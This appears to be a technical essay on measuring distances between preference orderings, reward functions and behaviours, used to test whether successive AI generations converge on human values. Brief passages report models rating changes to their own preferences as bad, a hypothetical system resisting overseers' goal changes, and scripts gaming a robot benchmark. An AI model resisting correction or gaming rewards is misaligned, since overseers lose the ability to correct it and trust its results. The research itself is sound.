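Under the Kendall distance, a process is a contraction only if it removes every difference between rankings in one generation. Two rankings that differ by one swap of adjacent items are at distance 1. A contraction must bring them closer, and since the distance is always a whole number, it must give both the same successor. A series of such swaps can turn any ranking into any other, so all rankings must have the same successor.

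An argument about rankings has to rest on a weaker claim, such as that each generation at least halves the number of pairs reversed relative to one target ranking. In the example, the 99 reversals might fall to 49, 24, 12, 6, 3, 1 and then 0. The system's ranking would converge on the target, but after the first step its favourite could still be the fiftieth-best outcome.

### Weighting by choices

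Nishimura and Ok (2022), in *A class of dissimilarity semimetrics for preference relations*, propose comparing rankings by the choices they lead to. In their example with five ranked options, Kemeny and Snell's distance between the old and new rankings is 2 whether the top two options are swapped or the bottom two. But swapping the top two changes the agent's choice from all eight menus that contain both, while swapping the bottom two changes it only when those two are the only options.

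Their *top-difference* distance is the number of options that one agent would choose and the other wouldn't, added up over every possible menu. On rankings without ties, this amounts to weighting swaps of neighbours by their place in the ranking. With five options, swapping the top two counts for 16, and the swaps below that count for 8, 4 and 2.

This helps with the system that ranks the worst of 100 outcomes first. It chooses wrongly from every menu that contains the worst outcome and at least one other, which is about half of all menus, so its distance rises from 2% of the maximum to about 50%. But another system might put the best outcome first and reverse the order of the other 99.

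| | Share of pairs reversed | Share of maximum top-difference distance | Choice from all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome moved to the top | 2% | about 50% | the worst |
| Best outcome kept, the rest reversed | 98% | about 50% | the best |

The Kendall distance ranks these two systems in the wrong order, and the top-difference distance doesn't show which is better. The top-difference distance weights every menu equally, but an AI that could bring about any of the 100 outcomes would face only the full menu. If people instead offered the AI a few options at a time, the second system would be wrong about half the time or more. So the right weights depend on which menus the system will face, and those menus may change as later generations gain more power.

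Nishimura and Ok also allow weights on the options, so that wrongly choosing a catastrophe could count for more than wrongly choosing a slightly worse holiday. Whoever supplies the weights has to know which options are catastrophes.

### Infinitely many outcomes

Counting pairs fails when there are infinitely many outcomes. Economists met this problem early, because people can buy any quantity of a good. In *Neighboring Economic Agents* (1969), Gerard Debreu addressed it by representing a preference as the set of all pairs (x, y) in which the agent likes x at least as much as y. Two preferences are close if every pair in either set lies near some pair in the other. Thus if one agent would take ten apples over seven pears, the other would take something very like ten apples over something very like seven pears. The Hausdorff distance between the two sets is the farthest that any pair in either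 set lies from the nearest pair in the other.

This distance can limit harm. Let g(x) be how good outcome x really is, and suppose that g changes by at most ℓ for each unit of distance between outcomes. Let the AI's preferences be at distance h from the right ones. The AI likes its favourite outcome x at least as much as the best outcome y, so there must be outcomes x′ and y′, within h of x and y, with x′ really at least as good as y′. Then

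g(x) ≥ g(x′) − ℓh ≥ g(y′) − ℓh ≥ g(y) − 2ℓh.

The AI loses at most 2ℓh. If outcomes lie on a line from the worst at 0 to the best at 1, a system that ranks the worst outcome first is at distance at least 0.5, however well it ranks the others.

But Debreu's distance between preferences needs a distance between outcomes. If small steps between outcomes can destroy most of their value, then ℓ is huge and the bound is useless. Someone still has to say which outcomes are similar, which is John Wentworth's point about the fragility of value.

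Much of the later work in economics keeps only the topology, which determines which sequences of preferences converge but not how fast. The choice of topology still matters, because it determines which rules for combining several people's preferences into one are continuous, meaning that small enough changes in people's preferences never make the result jump. In 1980 Graciela Chichilnisky proved that for some natural spaces of preferences, no continuous rule can both treat people equally and return any preference that they all share.

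To see why in a simple case, suppose two people each have a preference that is a direction on a compass. Keep one person's direction fixed and turn the other's through a full circle. If the rule is continuous, the combined direction ends where it began, having gone round some whole number of times, k. Because the rule treats people equally, k is the same whichever person's direction turns. Turning both together has the same effect as turning one and then the other, so the combined direction goes round 2k times. But if both directions always match, the combined direction must match them too, so it goes round exactly once, which is impossible because 2k cannot equal 1 when k is a whole number.

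Le Breton and Uriarte (1990) examined how far the impossibility depends on the topology. An extreme case shows that the topology matters at least somewhat. If any two different preferences are at distance 1, no preference has close neighbours, so every rule counts as continuous. The rule "take whichever of the two directions has the smaller compass bearing" then meets all three conditions, even though it jumps when a bearing passes from 359 degrees to 0. Chichilnisky returned to the question in 1991, using a topology in the tradition of Debreu's, and identified several spaces of preferences on which suitable rules exist.

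This matters for AI when developers fit a system to several overseers. Depending on which preferences the overseers could have, a fair rule for combining them may sometimes turn a tiny change in one overseer's preferences into a large change in the system's target.

### Incomplete preferences

So far every agent has been able to rank any two outcomes or call them equal. The philosopher Ruth Chang disputes this in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), arguing that two options can be "on a par", meaning they are comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equally good.

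The usual argument for this uses small improvements. Suppose you judge that a career in law is neither better nor worse than one in philosophy. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary in law would settle the matter. For many people it wouldn't. (A sceptic can answer that one of the careers is better and you just don't know which.)

If Chang is right, no single utility function can represent human values, because of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. Distances designed for complete rankings don't work either, but Kenneth Bogart extended Kemeny and Snell's distance to incomplete preferences by adding 1 for each pair that one agent ranks and the other doesn't. If 10% of pairs are on a par for humans, an AI that ranks those pairs but agrees with humans on all the others is still 5% of the maximum distance from human values. In that case, a training process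 that always produces complete rankings can never reach human values.

Bogart's distance also gives odd results. In an example from Nishimura and Ok, one agent ranks four options, another swaps the second and the last, and a third can't compare any of them. Bogart's distance puts the second and third agents both at 6 from the first. The top-difference distance puts the second at 8 and the third at 17, which seems more reasonable.

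But the top-difference distance is only a pseudometric, because it gives distance zero between an agent that finds everything equal and one that can't compare anything, since both could choose any option from any menu. For law and philosophy, the difference shows up only when someone adds the better-paid legal job to the list. The agent who thought the careers equal must then prefer that job to philosophy, while the agent who thought them on a par need not.

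Incomparability can also appear in the limit of a sequence of complete, consistent preferences. Suppose outcomes lie on a line, with a bad one at the left end, a good one at the right, and a continuous range between them, separated from each end by a gap. Across this middle range, each generation's preferences rise and fall between "as bad as the left end" and "as good as the right end", in more and narrower waves than the previous generation's. These preferences converge under Debreu's distance. In the limit, an outcome in the middle counts as no better and no worse than either end, yet the right end is still better than the left. The limit is therefore not a ranking, but it has a pattern found among options on a par.

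Under Debreu's distance, the set of complete rankings therefore isn't the complete space that the contraction theorem requires. (The two uses of "complete" are unrelated.) A contraction argument has to either count limits outside this set as possible values or explain why no lineage would approach one.

### Moral judgements as regions in a space

The philosopher Martin Peterson makes a more hopeful case for a geometry of values. The points in his space are situations in which somebody has to choose, and the distance between two points reflects how morally similar people judge the situations to be. Each moral principle has a paradigm case, a situation to which it clearly applies. Peterson uses five principles, concerning costs and benefits, precaution, sustainability, autonomy and fairness. Any new situation falls under the principle whose paradigm case is nearest. This rule divides the space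 into one region for each principle, a division called a Voronoi tessellation.

This approach is based on Aristotle's idea that like cases deserve like treatment. Peterson also sees a practical advantage, since engineers could build the approach into a machine without first writing down a utility function.

This approach also suits contraction arguments because small errors affect only borderline cases. Suppose the paradigm case for precaution is at 0 on a line and the one for costs and benefits is at 10, so the boundary is at 5. If an AI misplaces the second paradigm case at 12, the boundary moves to 6, and only situations between 5 and 6 fall under a different principle. But a borderline case can still have high stakes. A decision about a dangerous virus might be about equally similar to both paradigm cases, while the two principles recommend opposite actions.

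In this picture, a value system is a division of the space, not a point in it. Judging how close two systems are therefore also requires a distance between divisions, such as the share of situations that the two systems put under different principles. That share depends on how often each kind of situation comes up, just as the choice-based distance depended on the menus.

Peterson and the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors, whose theory of conceptual spaces the approach draws on, later proposed two numerical measures of alignment in *How to measure value alignment in AI* (2023). The measures are again based on similarity and are meant to show whether one AI is better aligned with human morality than another. Such measures assess the match only in the situations the researchers include.

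Judged similarity may not be a distance. In experiments published in 1977, the psychologist Amos Tversky found that people rated North Korea as more similar to China than China to North Korea, which violates symmetry. Tversky also gave an example that seems to violate the triangle inequality: Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are near each other, and Cuba was similar to Russia in its politics, but Jamaica isn't at all similar to Russia. Moral cases can easily follow the same pattern if the first and second have similar victims, and the second and third have similar motives.

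The standard statistical method for turning similarity ratings into a map produces one even when the ratings don't fit it exactly. The method determines only relative positions, so rotating, flipping or enlarging the map doesn't change how well it fits. Researchers therefore need a rule for aligning an AI's map with a human one before comparing them.

Even a perfect map of people's judgements would record only what people think, which may be wrong. Peterson grants that the majority can be mistaken and says the approach doesn't try to derive what ought to be from what is.

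### Whether language models have orderings

All these distances assume that an AI system has preferences stable enough to compare. The main evidence that language models have such preferences comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. They asked most questions ten times and presented each pair in both orders. They then fitted a statistical model in which each outcome's utility has its own mean and variance.

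The fit improved as models became more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Larger models also had utilities that were more similar to one another. But they rated futures in which their own preferences had been reversed as worse, and the stronger the preference, the worse the rating, which is less encouraging for the basin argument. Mazeika and colleagues saw no sign in this that current models actively resist change.

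In their best-known finding, Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell's *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested GPT-4o on the same countries but changed the answer options. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, the model again favoured some countries. On a five-point scale, it chose "No preference" for every pair, so all 11 countries scored 0.50.

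In a separate test, Khan and colleagues gave five models 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of words, often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also told models to answer as people from particular countries would, and measured the distance between the models' answers and those people's answers. With one prompt, this distance was on average 6.14 times the distance between people in different countries, and with an optimised prompt it was 1.94 times.

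GPT-4o may have preferences about lives despite its neutral answers. Developers train models to give even-handed answers, and Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that the model may deny such a preference when asked directly. But the forced choices don't show that it would sacrifice ten Americans, since a slight preference on each question can add up to a large exchange rate.

Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's utilities stayed highly correlated when they translated the questions, rephrased them or relabelled the options. This is compatible with what Khan and colleagues found, because a correlation over 500 very different outcomes stays high even if many preferences between closely ranked outcomes change. For example, a model can reliably prefer a kayak to an asteroid strike while its ranking of two national policies depends on the format.

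They also interpret some order effects as indifference. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o picked whichever option came first. It consistently took the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Counting the $3,000 case as a tie improved the fit to the model's other choices. But parity would produce the same three answers. If the model were indifferent at $3,000, it should take $3,100 over the car, whereas if the options were on a par, it might still pick whichever came first.

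Newer studies mostly replicate the fits but don't settle what they mean. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven newer models in four domains and predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices, but it also reports a gap between those utilities and how the models behave. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) looked at choices between real tasks instead of stated opinions about outcomes, and again found that more capable models are more coherent. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) examined models' judgements about what *people* prefer, which a successor might learn from, and found that one stable utility in dollars could not reproduce the average judgements.

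Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that a single ranking is the wrong description of a model's preferences. They had seven open models choose between pairs of items from lists of 50, such as jokes or the possible victims of a runaway car. If a model has a single ranking and its judgements of every item are equally noisy, whenever it tends to choose x over y and y over z, it should choose x over z at least as often as it makes either of those choices. In nearly every test, the models broke this rule far more often than chance would explain. One model would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive and the executive before an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman before the athlete.

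Their rule is stricter than Mazeika and colleagues' model, which lets some outcomes be noisier than others. Suppose x scores 2 and y scores 1, both with almost no noise, while z scores 0 with a standard deviation of 2. The agent then picks x over y nearly always but x over z only 84% of the time, which breaks the rule even though the scores give a single ranking. A cycle like the one with the athlete is stronger evidence against a single ranking, because independent noise of this kind can't produce it.

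Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model contains several consistent rankings and uses one of them for each choice. A mixture of rankings often predicted unseen choices better than a single ranking did. For the car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.00 in Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 in DeepSeek-R1 14B. Two models can therefore look similar on average but have different component rankings, or look different on average but share a component. However, some models also needed several rankings for the populations of American cities, so a mixture may sometimes reflect confusion rather than several sets of values.

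In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct test of moral rankings. They asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, covering seven principles such as fairness and loyalty. They used six sets of scenarios, each in two presentation orders, which makes 60 cases across the five models. In 36 of the 60, the majority choices fitted a single ranking, whereas coin flips over the 21 pairs of principles would do so about once in 400 attempts. But the model followed the ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair in only eight cases.

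A mixture of rankings did no better, fitting 13 of the 60. The mixtures of Chawla and colleagues are a special case of what this test allows, so the two results seem to conflict. But they concern different questions, models and items, and a mixture can predict better than a single ranking and still be wrong.

Changing which violation came first altered the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one case the model Grok almost reversed its ranking, and counting the pairs that changed order gives a Kendall distance of 18 out of a possible 21. After Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all its sets, four of the five models, including Grok, had clear rankings, and these differed from one another by at most two pairs. The distance between Grok's two rankings was therefore much larger than the distance between its average ranking and that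 of any of the other three.

Averaging can create a ranking that was never there. Suppose that in one set of scenarios a model judges x worse than y 90% of the time, y worse than z 90% of the time, and x worse than z 40% of the time. In another set the figures are 40%, 40% and 90%. Each set contains a cycle, but the averages are all 65%, which gives the tidy ranking x, y, z. (Mazeika and colleagues averaged over wordings and repeated questions about the same outcomes, not over different scenarios, so this problem affects their results less.)

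Wasson and colleagues tested the models with reasoning switched off, using the probabilities of each model's first word. Models that reason before answering may well be more consistent, or consistent in a different way.

Comparing choice probabilities directly avoids assuming that each system has a ranking. The average gap between two systems' probabilities on a fixed list of questions is well defined even if both systems have cyclic preferences. This gap is a metric on the tables of probabilities but, like any distance based on a fixed set of tests, only a pseudometric on the systems, because different systems can give the same probabilities on every listed question. However, these probabilities describe what a system does when asked in a particular way, and a system with cyclic preferences may have no favourite outcome. In that case, bounds on the harm done by an agent pursuing its favourite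 outcome do not apply.

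## Distances between reward functions

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error, and its goal is expressed as a *reward function*. A reward function R assigns a numerical reward R(s, a, s′) to each step, in which the system takes action a in state s and reaches state s′. A *policy* is a rule for how the system acts in each state. Its *return* is the total reward it collects on average, with rewards t steps away multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. A reward function therefore ranks all possible policies by their returns.

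Researchers looking for a relevant distance have made the most progress with reward functions. They have found a family of distances that bound regret, and have proved that any other distance with the same guarantees is essentially the same.

### Straight-line distance

Suppose a system chooses once among three outcomes, or gambles between them, and the reward function R gives the outcomes rewards of 10, 0 and −10. The obvious way to compare R with another reward function is the straight-line (L2) distance. You square the difference between the two rewards for each outcome, add up the squares and take the square root.

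Multiplying R = (10, 0, −10) by 1,000 gives (10,000, 0, −10,000), which ranks all gambles exactly as R does, yet the L2 distance between the two is about 14,128. The reward functions 0.01·R = (0.1, 0, −0.1) and −0.01·R = (−0.1, 0, 0.1) rank all gambles in opposite orders but are only about 0.28 apart. The reward function (10, 1, −11) disagrees with R only slightly, but it is about 1.41 from R, five times the distance between those two opposites.

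Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) state this objection in general form in *STARC*. You can make the L2 distance arbitrarily large between equivalent goals and arbitrarily small between opposite goals by choosing the multiplier.

### Building the STARC distance

STARC ("standardised reward comparison") is a family of distances that Skalse and colleagues designed to avoid this. Each one removes the differences between reward functions that never affect the ranking of policies, rescales the results to length one, and measures the distance between them.

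With a single choice, the only difference to remove between reward functions is an added constant. Adding 5 to every outcome's reward changes no preference, so you subtract the average reward, which turns (15, 5, −5) back into (10, 0, −10).

Reward functions for tasks with many steps can differ in more ways that don't matter. One such difference comes from *potential shaping*, which programmers use to reward a system for making progress. They choose a number Φ(s), the potential, for each state and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a robot's halfway point has a potential of 5, while every other state has 0. The robot gets a bonus of 4.5 for reaching the halfway point. If it leaves on the next step, it loses 5, which is discounted to 4.5 and cancels the bonus. In general, all the potentials cancel except the one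 for the starting state, which changes every policy's return by the same amount.

The other kind is redistribution between next states. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, rewards of 10 and 0 for reaching them are worth the same on average as 5 and 5. If a step can't happen in the environment, its reward can be any number without changing the average.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that in a fixed environment, two reward functions rank all policies the same way exactly when you can turn one into the other by shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. (Adding a constant to every reward counts as shaping.) Their standard version of STARC takes all the reward functions that differ from R only by shaping and redistribution, and keeps the one with the smallest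 L2 length. With 100 states and 4 actions, a reward function is a list of 40,000 numbers, and this step leaves only the 300 dimensions that affect the ranking of policies.

You then divide each vector by its length. R has a length of 14.14, so it becomes (0.707, 0, −0.707), as does 1000·R. The opposite reward function −0.01·R becomes (−0.707, 0, 0.707), and (10, 1, −11) becomes (0.671, 0.067, −0.738). The STARC distance is half the straight-line distance between the resulting vectors, so it runs from 0 to 1.

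| Pair | L2 distance | STARC distance | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| R and 1000·R | 14,128 | 0 | none |
| 0.01·R and −0.01·R | 0.28 | 1 | 100% |
| R and (10, 1, −11) | 1.41 | 0.041 | 7.1% |

The last column shows the most you could lose, measured by the first reward function, R, if you used the second to choose between any two policies. The loss is given as a share of the gap between the best and worst returns. For (10, 1, −11), the worst case is a choice between the middle outcome and a gamble with a 4/7 chance of the best outcome and a 3/7 chance of the worst. Both are worth 1 under the second reward function, so a system following it might take the middle outcome. Under R, the gamble is worth 1.43 and the middle outcome 0, so the loss is 7.1% of the full range of 20.

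Rescaling places every reward function on the surface of a sphere, except those that give every policy the same value, which stay at the centre. The STARC distance between two points on the surface depends only on the angle between them. Opposite reward functions are 1 apart, and uncorrelated ones, which are at right angles, are about 0.71 apart. Those at the centre are 0.5 from every point on the surface.

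Halving a system's rewards now leaves it at the same point. A lineage of paperclip maximisers therefore can't appear to approach human values just because all the numbers are getting smaller, as it could when distance was the raw difference in utility.

### EPIC and DARD

Two earlier distances had the same aim but weaker guarantees. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues introduced EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison) in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). EPIC removes shaping by averaging rewards over a chosen distribution of states and actions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two reward functions after shaping is removed. With equal weight on the three outcomes above, this formula gives the same distances as STARC.

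The two come apart in tasks with many steps, because EPIC ignores which steps the environment allows. This was deliberate. A learned reward function may end up in an environment where nobody has tested it, and EPIC's regret bound holds there too. If one system follows the best policy for reward function A and another follows the best policy for B, the second system's regret by A's standards is at most

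16K · ‖A‖ · EPIC(A, B) / (1 − γ).

Here ‖A‖ is the L2 length of A, and K accounts for steps that the two policies take more often than they appear in the comparison data. With γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 1,600 × K, so the bound is often loose.

Skalse and colleagues found a deeper problem. The bound grows with the length of A, not with the range of returns that policies can achieve. Suppose two reward functions both give a huge reward for teleporting to the goal, which is impossible, and have exactly opposite preferences about everything possible. The teleporting rewards dominate the correlation, so the EPIC distance is close to 0, but the best policy for one is the worst for the other. EPIC therefore gives no upper bound on regret as a share of the range of achievable returns.

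The EPIC distance gives no lower bound either. Suppose a system gets a reward only for pulling a certain lever, after which it either stays where it is or moves. One reward function gives 1 for staying and 0.1 for moving, and the other swaps these values. Both rank policies by how much lever-pulling they lead to in every environment, yet the EPIC distance between them isn't zero.

Blake Wulfe and colleagues proposed DARD, the "dynamics-aware reward distance", in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022). DARD uses knowledge of how the environment works to mostly avoid evaluating a learned reward function far from its training data. Their experiments suggest that DARD predicts performance reliably if the environment works similarly in testing and in use. But they did not prove a regret bound, and Skalse and colleagues suspect that there might not be one. DARD also lacks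 a lower bound on regret, because rewards for impossible steps can still affect it. In one example with three states in a loop, two reward functions give zero for every possible step and differ only on impossible ones, but the DARD distance between them is not zero.

| | EPIC | DARD | STARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores potential shaping | yes | yes | yes |
| Ignores redistribution between next states | no | no | yes |
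| Upper bound on regret, as a share of the range | no | none proved | yes |
| Lower bound on regret | no | no | yes |
| Works without knowledge of the environment | yes | no | no |

STARC also predicts regret better than EPIC and DARD, at least in small environments. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in randomly generated environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC distance built most like them.

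STARC needs estimates of how much reward a policy will go on to collect from each state. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) object that getting these estimates can take about as much computation as training a policy, which these distances were meant to avoid. They propose another distance, SRRD, for the common case where data cover only a few of the conceivable moves between states. In a grid of 100 squares, for example, there are at least 10,000 conceivable moves from one square to another, but a system that can only step to neighbouring squares will make fewer than 400 of them.

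### The uniqueness theorem

Fix an environment, and let r(A, B) be the largest possible loss in the sense of the earlier table: the most you could lose by A's standards, as a share of the range, if B chose between two policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that for every STARC distance d there are positive constants b and L such that, for all reward functions A and B,

b · d(A, B) ≤ r(A, B) ≤ L · d(A, B).

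The upper bound is the relevance condition that a contraction argument needs. For any two policies, good or bad, if B prefers one to the other, following that preference loses at most L · d(A, B) in reward under A. The lower bound guarantees that if the distance is large, A and B disagree on some choice where following B's preference would lose a lot of reward under A.

Any other distance with both bounds is *bilipschitz equivalent* to d, meaning that each is at most a constant multiple of the other. This is because, if d′ has the constants b′ and L′, then d′ ≤ r/b′ ≤ (L/b′) · d, and likewise d ≤ (L′/b) · d′. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes the result in the same terms.

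This is the strongest answer available to the objection that any distance between values is arbitrary. Several distances between preference orderings had arguments in their favor, but here one requirement determines the distance up to constant factors. Anyone who wants a different distance has to explain what is wrong with that requirement.

The lower bound rules out crude distances that the relevance test allows, such as one which assigns distance 1 to any two reward functions that rank policies differently. That distance passes the relevance test with L = 1, because no loss can exceed the whole range. It fails the lower bound, because two reward functions can rank policies differently and still be so similar that no choice between policies causes more than a tiny loss.

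The theorem moves the choice from the distance to the definition of regret. That is progress, because it is easier to argue about which losses matter than about which geometry is right. A different definition would lead to a different distance. For example, R and (10, 9, −10) have the same best outcome, so a system that simply takes its favourite outcome loses nothing. The STARC distance between them is still 0.24, because the two reward functions differ on gambles. A system with the second would accept the middle outcome over a gamble with a 95% chance of the best and a 5% chance of the worst, and so lose 45% of the range. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of regret is fairly strong and that a weaker one might allow more permissive distances.

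"Up to constant factors" can also hide a lot. Take the earlier system that chooses among a million outcomes and has everything right except that the best and worst are swapped. If the true utilities are evenly spread, the standard STARC distance between the system's values and the right ones is about 0.0024. But you can also build a STARC distance from the largest gap for any single outcome, and this puts them at 1, the maximum. The system picks the worst outcome either way, so under the first distance L must be at least 408. The two distances are equivalent in the theorem's sense, and they always agree about whether a sequence converges to a given reward function. But 0.0024 sounds safe and 1 doesn't. (Two such distances can also disagree about whether a single step shrinks the error.)

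### What the theorem leaves out

Both bounds assume finitely many states and actions. You can still estimate STARC distances in continuous environments, but the estimates may be poor. Skalse and colleagues tried this with a simulated robot arm, on a scale from 0 to 2. They estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward function and a shaped version of itself, when the correct distance is 0. This estimate was probably too high because noise can only add to a sum of absolute gaps. For the true reward function and its exact opposite, they estimated 1.71, when the correct distance is 2. The estimates put the reward functions in the right order, but a lineage of systems that had converged perfectly would still appear to be almost halfway to the opposite goal.

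The distance also depends on the environment. Redistribution depends on which steps are possible and how likely they are, so changing the environment can separate two reward functions that were at distance 0. Some dependence of this kind is unavoidable. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance can give a lower bound on regret in every environment, because in some environments actions make no difference and all policies do equally well.

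Regret as a share of the range can be misleading when the range includes a catastrophe. Suppose a flourishing future is worth 100, a bleak one 0 and a catastrophe −1,000,000. A guarantee that a system will lose no more than 0.01% of the range still allows a loss of 100, which is the whole difference between the flourishing future and the bleak one.

A distance between reward functions also assumes that a reward function can represent the values in question. If some options are on a par, or if a model's preferences run in cycles, no reward function fits them exactly. The distance also doesn't measure how a system responds to correction, unless its reward function covers that. Two systems with the same slightly wrong reward function are at distance 0 even if one lets its overseers change its goals and the other resists. Christiano's basin argument depends on this difference.

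Even if a reward function would fit a system, someone has to infer it from the system's behaviour. If the system chooses in one of the slightly noisy ways that researchers usually assume, its full behaviour in an environment determines its reward function up to STARC distance 0. But Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that a very mild mistake about how a system's behaviour depends on its goals can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function.

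### Training error and regret

The easiest distance for engineers to measure is a learned reward function's error on its training data. This error is an average over the situations in the data, while regret depends on the situations a policy brings about. Low training error therefore does not guarantee low regret, as Fluri and colleagues (2024) state in the subtitle of *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*.

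As in the example with a million outcomes, the average error can be tiny even when the error on one step is large, and a system that maximises the learned reward may find that step and repeat it. If the data include every possible step, a small enough average error guarantees low regret, because the error on any one step is at most the average error divided by that step's share of the data. But if a step makes up only one millionth of the data, the average error must be far below one millionth to guarantee low regret, and there is no guarantee for steps that never appear in the data.

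Gleave and colleagues built a reward function called Mirage to show this. In their simulated maze, a system has to get round a wall to reach a goal. Mirage equals the true reward except near one distant spot beyond the wall, away from the best route, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. They measured Mirage's EPIC distance from the true reward on three datasets and compared it with the distance for a reward function that a network had learned by regression.

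| | Distance, random behaviour | Distance, expert behaviour | Distance, mixture | Return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00006 | 0.00005 | 0.00004 | −5.2 |
| Learned by regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

On the expert's data, Mirage was indistinguishable from the true reward, because the expert never went near the spot. On the random data, it was closer to the true reward than the regression model was. But the systems trained on Mirage performed very badly. The problem showed up only on the mixture, which combined the expert's ability to get around the wall with enough random movement to stray from the goal.

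Mirage was designed to mislead, but a similar failure occurred with two reward functions in the same study that were not. They came from a method that trains a policy and a reward function together. The policies trained this way did well, with returns of −5.1 and −5.4. When Gleave and colleagues trained new policies from scratch on the finished reward functions, the returns fell to −30.7 and −27.3. Apparently, the rewards were reasonable for the steps the original policies took but wrong for the steps the new ones tried. A successor that learns from its predecessor's reward function is in the same position as the new policies.

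### Opposite goals

In a finite environment, the STARC distance meets most of the contraction theorem's requirements. The space of standardised reward functions is complete, so a sequence of values whose terms get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit in the space. The space is also compact, so the chain converges even without a common shrinkage factor below 1, as long as each step brings every pair of distinct reward functions closer together. If the distance to the right goal goes to zero, regret does too.

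But a contraction over the whole space would have to bring every pair of goals closer together, including exact opposites. With k = 0.8, systems with goals R and −R would have successors no more than 0.8 apart. After ten generations, their descendants would be within 0.11 of each other. A system that wants people to flourish and one that wants them to suffer would then have descendants with almost the same goals.

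That can happen only if the process favours some goals over others. Suppose it doesn't, and reversing a system's goal simply reverses its successor's goal. Two systems with opposite goals then have successors with opposite goals, also at distance 1, and the same holds for all later generations unless one becomes completely indifferent. A process that helps each system pass on its own goals more skilfully, whatever they are, therefore can't be a contraction over the whole space. Something else, such as training data or overseers who correct the system, has to bring the goals closer together.

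An outside influence strong enough to overcome *any* starting goal would make the first system's values irrelevant, so there would be no need to get them nearly right. A plausible contraction claim therefore has to be local, applying within a specified region of reward functions that no generation leaves.

The natural region is a ball of radius ρ around the right goal g. It contains no exact opposites if ρ is below 0.71, but members on opposite sides of g can still disagree a good deal. With ρ = 0.26, they can be 0.5 apart. Suppose that the process shrinks distances in the ball by a factor of k, and that a system with exactly the right goal would have a successor at distance δ from g. By the triangle inequality, every successor of a system in the ball is within kρ + δ of g, so the lineage stays in the ball if δ ≤ (1 − k) · ρ. With k = 0.8 and ρ = 0.26, δ can be at most 0.052. Evidence could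 in principle refute the claim that a process meets these conditions, but not the claim that a basin exists somewhere.

Almost nobody has tracked reward distances over repeated revisions by an AI system. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) is an exception. It compares methods in which a language model writes a reward function for a simulated robot, then revises it based on how policies trained on it behave. The study measured the EPIC distance between each round's best reward function and the benchmark's own, which the model was not given. On ten manipulation tasks, four methods reached average distances of about 0.2 to 0.3, compared with 0.65 for random reward functions. Five rounds of revision then brought them no closer. Of the 40 combinations of method and task, the distance fell significantly in one and rose significantly in ten. On four other tasks, mostly about movement,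 the distance rose by 0.06 and 0.08 for two methods, stayed level for one, and fell by 0.10 for the other.

This doesn't refute contraction of values. One language model wrote the reward functions in every round, so there were no successors, and the methods selected for performance, not for closeness to the hidden reward function. The distances also came from steps taken by competent policies, the kind of data on which Mirage looked perfect. The benchmark's reward is itself a doubtful target on some tasks. Elsewhere in the study, simple scripts scored well on a humanoid robot's walking and crawling tasks by hopping backwards or rocking in place. Still, the EPIC distance and the benchmark score were almost uncorrelated (−0.08 and +0.08 on the two sets of tasks), so it would have been wrong to infer from improving scores that the reward functions were converging on the benchmark's.

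## Distances between behaviours

Inferring a system's reward function from its behaviour can go badly wrong. An alternative is to compare behaviour directly. People can observe behaviour and compare it across systems that have nothing in common internally, since a language model, a hand-written program and a person can all face the same request.

### Comparing two answers

Suppose someone asks an AI agent to free up space on a full disk. The agent either asks before deleting the old backups or deletes them immediately. System P asks with probability 0.9, and system Q with probability 0.5.

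The *total variation* distance is half the sum of the gaps between the two systems' probabilities for each answer. Both gaps are 0.4 here, so the distance is 0.4. Total variation is a metric and runs from 0 to 1. If every answer does between 0 and 1 units of harm, the distance also bounds the difference in expected harm between P and Q, which is at most 0.4 here.

The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* from P to Q is the average logarithm of the ratio between P's probability and Q's, weighted by how often P gives each answer:

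KL(P, Q) = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37.

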